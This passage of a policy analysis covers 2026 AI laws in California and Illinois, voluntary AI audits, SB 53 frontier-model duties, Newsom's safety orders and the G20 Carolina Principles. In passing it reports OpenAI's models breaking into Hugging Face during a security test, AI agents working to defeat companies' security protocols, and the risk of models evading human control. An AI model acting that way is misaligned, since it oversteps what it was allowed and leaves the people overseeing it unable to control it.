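The timetable seems to contain a mistake. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors on 1 January 2027, but the new protections do not start until 1 July. For those six months, the text requires neither the reminders every three hours nor the specific measures against sexual content. The suicide protocol and the general notice that a chatbot is not human remain in force.

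SB 867, if it became law, goes further for younger children by prohibiting the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots.

### The right to reach a human agent

AB 1609 covers customer-service chatbots used by businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States. It protects customers whose account address is in California. A business may not present such a chatbot as human. If customers are likely to be misled, the business must tell them clearly that they are dealing with AI.

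The more expensive duty is to provide human agents. During regular business hours, a customer must be able to ask for one through an ordinary command, menu choice or spoken request. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the business must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer has reached an agent, the business should try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

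The 15-minute target is not a strict limit, and missing it is not automatically a violation. A business meets the good-faith test if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A company with enough staff for normal demand would probably still comply if it missed the target on an unusually busy day, but one that deliberately kept too few agents would have a harder time defending itself.

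The law also does not cover services with a free option, which excludes much of what social media companies offer. Businesses that have no telephone support on 1 January 2027 do not have to add it, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way. The 15-minute target does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Hospitals and credit reporting agencies are exempt, as are telephone and water services that already comply with state customer-service rules. Pharmacies can comply by returning a call within one business hour.

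Business groups objected mainly to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter dated 15 June, called the requirements "significantly onerous" and argued that they could worsen service and raise costs for consumers. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, had earlier objected to a version that set a five-minute limit for reaching an agent and a ten-minute cap on total hold time. The final law is much more flexible, so that criticism now has less force.

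The bill's supporters replied that poor automated service already wastes consumers' time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the problem as "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that chatbots had become common "and everybody hates them", and argued that companies save on wages while customers waste time on problems that a person could solve in five minutes. The bill's sponsor, a district of the Communications Workers of America union, has an interest in preserving call-center jobs.

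The Office of Assemblymember Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026) cited access to medicines, health care, travel and utility accounts as examples of what was at stake, but the bill's exemptions exclude some of these services. For example, a patient trying to sort out a hospital bill gets no new right to reach a person, while a customer with a delayed flight does if the airline is large enough.

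### Hidden labels in AI-generated media

The California AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024, helps people check whether an image, video or recording came from an AI system. It relies on provenance data, information in a file about the file's origin and later changes. A *latent* disclosure is provenance data that a person cannot see or hear without a tool. A *manifest* disclosure is a label that anyone can notice.

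The Act used to cover only providers whose systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 removes that threshold, and its final text, in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. A start-up with a few thousand users now has the same basic duties as OpenAI or Google. In August, Morgan Lewis warned in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that the bill could "vastly expand" the law's scope.

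A provider must include a latent (hidden) disclosure in images, video and audio that its system creates or significantly alters, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and the individual file. SB 1000 also requires it to state whether the system created or altered the content and, from 2029, whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities. The disclosure must be permanent or extremely hard to remove, and it must follow or work with recognised industry standards. The duty does not apply to small edits, such as cropping and sharpening, or to text, such as a chatbot's written answers.

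Each provider must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures. SB 1000 renames it from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool", which is a better description because the tool only has to recognise content from the provider's own system. A negative result does not show that a picture is real, since another company's system may have made it. The tool may reveal personal information only with that person's express consent.

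SB 1000 also removes providers' duty to offer users a visible label. The legislature reasoned that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust in both. The old law didn't require anyone to use the label, but the change still leaves viewers more dependent on checking files themselves or on platforms that display the information. The legislature also passed AB 2713, which would revise large online platforms' duties to detect and show provenance data, but the bill's outcome is unconfirmed.

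The licensing rules also changed. Under the previous version, a provider had to require licensees by contract to keep the disclosures working. According to Morgan Lewis, if the provider learned that a licensee had disabled them, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours. Now the provider must tell licensees about their duties at the start. If the provider knows that a particular licensee has modified the system in a way that makes it noncompliant, it has 72 hours to end the license or send a warning. A licensee that receives a warning has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees.

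Each day counts as a separate violation, so a single failure could cost $150,000 over 30 days. Small developers are allowed to direct users to another company's verification tool that works with their disclosures. Assistive systems are exempt from the law until 2029, but a provider that falsely claims its system is assistive faces a penalty of $50,000 a day. SB 1000 also ends lawsuits over conduct that broke the August rules but does not break the new ones.

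### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

SB 1111 covers digital replicas, which imitate real, identifiable people. SB 1050 covers synthetic performers, which look or sound human but don't represent anyone in particular.

California already let people sue when someone used their name, voice or likeness without consent to advertise or sell something. SB 1111 adds digital replicas to what counts as a voice or likeness (GovBuddy, *SB 1111*, 2026). A digital replica is a highly realistic, computer-generated representation of an identifiable person who either did not give the performance or whose performance was fundamentally changed. The victim can claim $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use not already counted in the damages. A court can also order the material removed, normally within two business days. The consent rule still does not cover news, public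 affairs, sports coverage or political campaigns.

Under the second part of the law, using a digital replica with intent to impersonate someone now counts as false impersonation wherever California's criminal code requires proof of it. A caller who cloned a relative's voice to obtain money would be an obvious case.

The official digest calls both changes clarifications, which suggests that some victims may already have had a valid claim. Under SB 1111, they no longer have to argue that a computer-generated voice counts as theirs. The bill also helps employees whose image appears incidentally in an employer's advertisement, by removing the old law's presumption that the employer had not knowingly used the image without consent.

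Senator Angelique Ashby, who wrote the bill, argued that victims of AI deepfake images had no remedy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111*. The law covers only some of these cases. SB 1111 does not apply if someone makes a humiliating fake image but neither uses it commercially nor tries to impersonate the person, though other laws might.

SB 1050 requires a clear and conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement prominently features a synthetic performer, including in a voiceover. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1050* (2026). One reason for the bill was "Tilly Norwood", an AI-generated "actress" created in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) points out that laws on digital replicas do not cover Tilly Norwood,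 because the character does not correspond to a real person.

An advertiser can comply with a statement such as "no human performer is depicted". An advertiser that omits the disclosure risks claims under California's existing false advertising and unfair competition laws. Greenspoon Marder's *New York Started It, California Looks to Be Next* compares the bill with New York's law, which sets its own civil penalties and covers any use of a synthetic performer that the advertiser knows about. California's rule applies only to prominent use, so a synthetic figure in the background of a crowd scene would probably need no disclosure.

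The three media bills met much less resistance than the workplace and customer-service bills. The committee that considered SB 1000 in April received no timely opposition, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1000 (Becker)*. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1111* (2026) listed no known opponents. Even the Reason Foundation, usually sceptical of regulation, wrote in *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026) that the bill on advertisements addressed "a genuine issue".

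Newsom had raised the main objection to rules of this kind when he vetoed SB 11, the forerunner of SB 1111. The new law drops the warning labels he objected to and relies on existing legal claims and crimes, so it mainly targets people who misuse a replica.

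## California's voluntary audits of AI systems

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditors of AI systems. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors and rules on their independence. California's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

Neither law requires companies to have their AI audited. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows companies to develop, deploy and operate AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. An audit is compulsory only if another law requires it, as SB 1119 does for larger operators of companion chatbots.

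No IVO exists yet. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the agency then has a year to decide how auditors apply and what they must show.

### What the legislature removed from SB 813

The final version of SB 813 does not create a state commission on AI safety, although some descriptions of the law include one. GovBuddy's summary contains this error directly above the final text.

The March 2025 version had no commission. It would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI products. Developers would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but injured people would have lost a way to obtain compensation.

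The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the January 2026 version of the bill, which included the commission. By June the bill no longer offered immunity. The commission would have had seven members, including the Attorney General and representatives of AI businesses, workers and civil society. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum for complying with state law and a higher one for systems that went well beyond the minimum. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the higher standard.

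The legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards between the committee's hearing on 1 July and the final votes on 30 August. Instead, the agency must look at existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. SB 813 does not require any state body to decide how safe an AI system should be.

The narrower bill also met less resistance. An earlier version passed the Senate in January by 31 votes to 7. The final version passed the Assembly by 67 to 6, and no senator voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

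### One audit from start to finish

Suppose that in 2029 a large AI developer wants an outside auditor to check whether it follows the safety framework that state law requires it to publish.

The auditor could be an individual, a partnership, a university, a nonprofit or a company. To become an IVO, it applies to the agency, giving its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses, and how it handles conflicts of interest. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading statements in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity.

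The developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates but prohibits any fee that depends on the result.

No single official standard applies to the audit. An IVO uses the methods it described in its application. AB 1405 also applies because the audit concerns compliance with state law. Its final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. These might come from the International Organization for Standardization or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency.

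At the end, the auditor gives the developer a signed report. It must cover:

- the scope of the audit, its results and the evidence for them;
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the developer has followed its internal safety standards, if these are part of the audit;
- anything the auditor could not assess, including gaps in its access to systems or information.

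Neither law requires the developer or the auditor to publish this report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting documents for at least ten years.

An IVO must submit a yearly report about itself to the agency and the legislature. The report summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes to its application information, its funding or its governance that bear on its independence. It might not show whether any particular AI system passed. The IVO may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

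If someone sues the developer over harm caused by its model, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as evidence that it took care, but may still lose. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make the developer liable.

Under this rule, a favourable audit helps a defendant a little, but a critical one leaves a detailed record of known problems, which a claimant's lawyers would probably try to obtain. A company that expects bad results may therefore choose not to be audited.

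### The register and its independence rules

The register must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The child-safety audits under SB 1119 probably qualify, so registered auditors should have some legally required work from the start.

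An IVO that assesses only dangers no state law addresses is probably not conducting a covered audit. AB 1405's rules on report contents and on keeping records for ten years would then not apply, and the IVO would be subject only to SB 813's more general criteria.

The register will show each auditor's name, contact details and certifications, the laws it audits against, and its standard procedure. Auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedure. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not punish employees who report violations.

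AB 1405 tries to keep auditors independent in four main ways:

1. An auditor may not take the job if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a relationship.
2. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the company.
3. Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company while the audit is going on.
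4. An auditor may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them accept one the day after they finish. Auditors who hope to work for an AI company therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the ban on negotiating during the audit only partly solves this problem.

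Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, if their reports cover the subjects AB 1405 requires. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back to it. This makes it easier for established accounting firms to enter the market, but accounting experience alone does not qualify anyone to test an AI model, and AB 1405 separately requires each audit team to have the necessary expertise.

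Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year under a 2025 version of the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors shared the lower figure equally, each would pay $50,000 a year.

### What an audit could check under SB 53

For the companies that build the most powerful models, the most important state law to audit against is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026.

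SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its fullest duties apply to large frontier developers, which train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risks". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists examples of these risks: AI that helps someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own, or evades human control.

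Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. They generally have 15 days if unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, leads to injury or damage. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The law protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty that the Attorney General enforces (Governor of California, 2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

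An auditor could test most of these duties against a company's internal records:

| Duty under SB 53 | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Whether the company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results |
| Describe how it protects models from theft or tampering | Whether the described protections exist and work |
| Report critical safety incidents on time | Whether internal incident logs match the reports sent to the state |
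| Respect whistleblower protections | Whether contracts or managers discourage staff from reporting dangers |

The first check would probably be the most useful, because an outsider can read a company's published framework but usually cannot see whether the company followed it. If a company promises in its framework to test, before release, whether each new model can help users with biological weapons, an auditor with access to the test records can establish whether the company ran those tests.

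The same audit could not establish whether the promise was good enough. While SB 53 was still a bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it did not prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans. A company can follow a weak plan perfectly and receive a clean report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a standard or a defined set of expectations. SB 813 partly addresses this problem by letting IVOs assess risk directly, but the legislature removed the official safety standards they would have used.

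California has twice come close to requiring such audits. SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have requested the unredacted reports, according to the bill's text on LegiPlex. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement to satisfy opponents and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

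### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois made audits compulsory when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The requirement starts in 2028.

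New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is closer to SB 53. It relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers.

The Illinois law makes California's voluntary approach matter less in practice for the largest companies. A developer based in California but covered by the Illinois law will need an annual audit whatever California decides. It may also be able to use that audit in California, because SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere.

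California may contribute a supply of qualified auditors, but its timetable is later than Illinois's. Audits in Illinois begin in 2028, while California's agency has until the start of that year to set its criteria for IVOs and until 2029 to open the register. Unless California moves faster than its laws require, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers could take place before its system is ready.

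### Whether voluntary audits change anything

The objection to SB 813 is that a careless company can decline to be audited. A company that agrees to an audit picks the auditor, pays for the audit and decides whether to publish the report. If the company finds the auditor too strict, it can hire another the next year, and neither law requires it to explain why.

The auditor also has no right of access to a model, which the EU's AI Office does have. In a June 2026 proposal that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Anthropic wanted developers to give independent evaluators their most capable models and an unredacted risk report, and the evaluators to publish a review stating where they disagreed. SB 813 does not guarantee access to the models or the report, or the publication of a review.

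The committee's examples of successful audits support the objection too. In the 1980s an audit of the flight-booking software American Airlines supplied to the industry found that it put the company's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favoured white faces. All three findings became public, and two came from outsiders the companies had not hired. A confidential report under SB 813 would put much less pressure on a company to change.

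The part of the objection about companies paying their own auditors is weaker. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and those audits are still useful. But companies listed on a stock exchange must have their accounts audited and publish the auditor's opinion, so they cannot skip the audit or withhold the opinion in a bad year.

Supporters see SB 813 mainly as preparation. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" and says it enacts a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. He had told the Assembly committee that independent experts could "nimbly adapt" standards as the technology changed. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored the bill.

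Bogen described the two laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit." If they are right, it will help to have rules for auditors in place before many companies have to hire one. The expectation of more audits may help explain why trade associations opposed a bill that places no requirements on developers.

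The preparation argument is reasonable, but it depends on later laws. Until a law requires audits, SB 813 will mostly attract companies that already want outside scrutiny, or whose customers and insurers ask for it. Some of these companies have arranged scrutiny without the state's help. Anthropic, for example, has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's.

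### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood

OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until Congress acts, he wrote, California "can help establish the rules of the road". He also endorsed SB 1119 and AB 1864, the gene synthesis law, and supported independent audits in a bill that Massachusetts is considering.

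The endorsement came after the legislature had passed the bills, so it could have influenced Newsom's decision but not their text. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported". OpenAI did support it in 2026, but lobbied against the bill in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into the programmers' platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the law by making developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. In September Lehane added that developers should promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had entered without permission.

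OpenAI could benefit commercially from tougher rules. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument about costs when opposing state rules a year earlier, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs while "early-stage teams often cannot". Voluntary audits put smaller firms at less of a disadvantage because a start-up can decline them, although large customers might come to expect an audit before they buy.

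Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the legislature was still considering it. By June 2026 the company wanted to go much further than SB 813 later did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

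### Newsom's move towards compulsory audits

Newsom soon treated the voluntary system as insufficient. On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, he issued an order on AI safety, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). It refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. In the order, Newsom told state agencies to fast-track SB 813 and AB 1405 and brought together experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

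The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout the training, development and deployment of models. Under these proposals, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input. The proposals would restore the official standards that the legislature removed from SB 813 in the summer and make independent checks compulsory.

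The recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so most of the work would fall to the next governor and legislature. In early December he was planning another executive order to help agencies carry out new AI safety laws faster by starting preparations before the laws pass, according to Wolffe (2026), *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*.

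## What the G20 ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The Carolina Principles encourage governments to apply existing law to new technologies where it fits, and to focus any new rules on the gaps. All 24 clauses concern what governments should do, and unlike the California laws, they create no duties for companies. None of the clauses mentions AI. The ministers wrote about "emerging technologies" in general, so the same clauses cover delivery drones and quantum computers.

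AI does appear by name in two documents that the ministers released alongside the Principles: a statement on six policy areas and a list of aims on training and skills called the AI Prosperity Objectives.

### From the laboratory to general use

The Principles have three parts, which follow a technology from research to everyday use. In Part I, on research, ministers aim to simplify grant applications, share useful results from abandoned projects, and fund basic science in ways that attract private investment. Part II, on testing products and first selling them, covers trials under relaxed rules, faster permits for pilot projects, and government purchases that give new products an early market. Part III is about widespread adoption and contains the main clauses on regulation.

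About ten of the 24 clauses relate to regulation, four in Part II and six in Part III. The rest mostly concern funding, infrastructure, training and cooperation. Each part opens with "We aim to", which is a weaker commitment than "we will".

### When governments should write new rules

Under clause III.1, governments aim to apply each sector's existing rules to AI where appropriate. For example, the medical device regulator would oversee an AI system that reads X-rays, and the banking regulator would oversee one that scores loan applicants. The ministers reason that these regulators know their field, have enforcement tools and understand the risks in context.

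This works less well for a general-purpose model, which belongs to no single sector. A model that can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack concerns many regulators, and perhaps none of them has the power to examine the model itself. Clause III.3 partly addresses this by giving regulators flexibility where existing frameworks "do not fit neatly".

US officials promoted Clause III.2 more than any other. Under it, ministers aim to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" and to fill gaps instead of duplicating protections. IANS reported that Kratsios, the White House co-host, gave the example of commercial drones, saying they needed new regulations because existing aviation rules could not handle large-scale drone delivery.

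Each government decides what counts as novel and whether its current law is adequate, so one that thinks its law deals badly with dangerous AI models could cite III.2 in support of a new AI law. The ministers left out the word "adequately" when they summarised the clause in their joint statement. The summary refers only to considerations that existing frameworks "cannot address", which is a stricter test. Under that test, a weak law that already covered a problem would be an argument against passing a better one.

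Clause III.4 favours performance-based standards, in which a regulator sets the required result, such as a maximum error rate for face recognition, and the company chooses how to achieve it. Such a rule can still apply when the technology changes, but someone must be able to measure the result. This is fairly easy for error rates, but there is no agreed test for whether a model might escape human control.

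In clause III.6, the ministers ask governments to consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". For example, a regulator that spends two extra years approving a diagnostic tool should count the patients whose illness the tool would have caught in that time. Counting them is reasonable, and the clause lists this cost as one factor among others. However, the Principles have no matching clause on the cost of adopting a technology too early, so they put more emphasis on the cost of delay.

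Clause III.5, on reviewing rules that no longer suit the technology in use, could lead a government to loosen or tighten its rules.

In clause II.1, the ministers support regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision while the regulator suspends some of the usual rules. They support these only if the exemptions are limited to selected provisions, the regulator maintains "appropriate risk management", and the law permits the arrangement. Under clause II.4, governments then use the results to revise rules or write new ones.

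Clause II.5 supports faster approval for pilot projects on the grounds that supervised environments carry lower risk. That is usually true of a drone flying over an empty field, but it is less certain for advanced AI, because a test environment does not always contain a model. The break-in during OpenAI's July security test showed this, although OpenAI was running that test itself, without a regulator's supervision.

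### The qualifying language

The ministers used "where appropriate" four times, including in the clauses on sandboxes, sector rules and performance standards. The preamble also allows for each member's legal framework and national circumstances. These qualifications would make it hard to show that any government had departed from the text.

Some of the qualifying phrases suit several members for different reasons. The preamble calls on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". A government with a strict AI law can cite this to justify keeping it. The phrase also suits Washington, which did not want international bodies overseeing AI. The ministers added that members may still take part in international discussions, but the text does not support common rules.

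The preamble also upholds "members' commitments to fundamental freedoms". European governments can read this phrase as covering the EU's AI Act, which lists protecting fundamental rights among its purposes. Members have made different commitments, so the phrase sets no common standard, and China and Germany could both accept it.

A risk-based approach places stricter rules on more dangerous uses. The term comes from the documents accompanying the Principles. In their joint statement, the G20 ministers supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to deploying technology where appropriate, and the AI Prosperity Objectives contain almost the same words. The Principles themselves refer to risk only in passing, for example in clause III.4, which mentions balancing risks against opportunities. MeriTalk, a US news site on government technology, nevertheless described the Principles as favouring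 "flexible, risk-based regulation".

The ministers wrote in the preamble that realising the benefits of new technology will require "all levels of government" to adopt policies that promote innovation. In the United States, that includes cities and states such as California. It would also include the regions of other federal countries, such as Germany, Canada and India. Federal officials could quote the phrase against state AI laws, but it has no legal effect on those laws, and any power to override them has to come from US law.

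### Copyright and standards in the ministerial statement

The agreed text differs from the US position most on copyright. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ministers to "make sure we embrace fair use, fair dealing", according to a transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Lutnick urges G20 countries to allow AI training for innovation* (2026). Fair use is the US doctrine allowing some use of copyrighted work without permission, and fair dealing is a narrower equivalent in countries such as Britain and Canada. According to a Reuters story on CTV News, Lutnick wanted governments to let AI companies train models on creators' work while finding a way to protect artists, but did not explain how. The same day, the US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the *New York Times* and other newspapers in a lawsuit over training data.

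The ministers mentioned neither doctrine in their statement. They recognised that both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright have helped balance the interests of creators and innovators in some countries. Requiring prior consent means an AI company has to ask before it uses a work, which is close to the opposite of fair use. The ministers also recognised the importance of "fair and appropriate remuneration", and left each member to settle how copyright applies to AI through its own legal process. A government could therefore cite the statement to support either free training or compulsory licensing.

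The ministers agreed that technical standards and regulations should be predictable and should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. They suggested using AI to compare countries' standards, which could spare companies from repeating the same tests in each market. They also encouraged "measurement science for AI", which would make it easier to write performance standards for things that nobody can yet measure well.

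The statement's strongest free-market sentence is that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. This concerns which models people choose, and it neither encourages nor rules out a government deciding which models companies may put on the market.

The section on supply chains criticises "unnecessary data localization mandates", which are laws requiring companies to keep data inside a country. Here too the adjective weakens the criticism, because a government with such a law presumably considers it necessary.

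The G20 (2026) published the AI Prosperity Objectives the same day. They set out nine aims, such as more apprenticeships and better AI training for teachers, but add no rules. Companies, universities and research institutions can support them through a voluntary "AI Prosperity Compact". The ninth aim includes clear communication about the use of AI at work, which the ministers hope to achieve through partnerships between government and business instead of a legal duty to notify staff.

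### What changed from the earlier G20 AI Principles

G20 ministers had already adopted a set of AI principles in 2019, under Japan's presidency. The ministers drew them from a text that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had agreed the month before. Like the Carolina Principles, the 2019 principles are not binding.

The first half of the older text contains five principles for those who develop and operate AI systems: benefit to people and the planet, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The second half contains recommendations to governments, including investment in research, skills and international cooperation.

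The Carolina Principles resemble only the second half of the 2019 text. The ministers had already encouraged controlled environments for testing AI that year and asked governments to review their regulations to support innovation, so neither was a new American demand. The first half has no counterpart in the Carolina Principles, which set no expectations for how a company should behave. They use the words "secure" and "trustworthy" several times but never "safety" or "fairness".

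The 2026 ministers left the older principles in place and acknowledged them in the joint statement and the AI Prosperity Objectives, but not in the Carolina Principles. "Acknowledge" is a fairly unenthusiastic word in a text of this kind. In 2023, G20 leaders in New Delhi had reaffirmed their commitment to the same principles.

The tone also changed from the previous year. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from an AI task force under South Africa's presidency, called for AI that is "fair, inclusive, safe, secure, trustworthy, responsible, ethical, and sustainable". The chairing country issues such a statement on its own authority, so it has less weight than an agreed text and can more easily include ambitious language.

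### How US officials presented the deal

Before the meeting, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that Kratsios planned to say countries that signed on would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations". After the speech, Rozen and Whittington reported that Kratsios said these countries had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. Both versions go somewhat further than the final text, in which ministers aim to "focus" new regulation on novel matters.

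Much of the press coverage followed the American account. Jiji Press's *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* described a call to refrain from regulation that would hinder corporate innovation. CTV News reported that G20 nations would aim to avoid new AI-specific regulations.

Comparing what US officials asked for with what the ministers accepted gives a better idea of the result:

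| What US officials wanted | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|
| No new bodies to oversee AI | Nothing on this subject |
| New regulation only for novel matters | A focus on novel matters that existing law does not adequately address |
| Acceptance of fair use in AI training | Recognition of both consent and copyright exceptions, with each country following its own legal process |
| A lighter approach than the EU's | No criticism of any member's laws, and a call for members to develop their own policies |

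The Principles mostly call for governments to use the rules they have rather than remove them, so "deregulation framework" is a poor description. Only a few clauses, mainly those on sandboxes, permits and regulatory review, could reduce existing requirements. The text does create a mild presumption against new laws, since a government that follows it would first check whether an existing law is enough.

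The label fits the hosts' presentation better. Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026) reports that Lutnick answered "No, the opposite" when asked whether the administration would regulate AI releases, imports and exports more heavily. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, told ministers by video that "a thicket of laws" already applies to AI, and opposed creating a new regulator. Kratsios was more moderate at times, as the drone example shows.

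The United States was urging other governments not to create AI regulators while its own officials were debating one, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). The proposed regulator would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers. The White House had also finalised, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. The review is voluntary and may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days, Axios reported, and Altman confirmed that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

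Lutnick said the ministers reached consensus because countries kept to the subject, whereas they sometimes "like to stay out of consensus to make a point". The many qualifications in the text probably helped too.

### What the company heads told ministers

The executives who spoke were mostly on the hosts' side, and several had a commercial interest in what they recommended.

Elon Musk wanted an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which new things are "default legal as opposed to default illegal". This principle is broader than anything in the agreed text. Under clause III.1, a new product must follow its sector's rules from the start, and in some sectors, such as medicines, a company by default may not sell a product until a regulator approves it.

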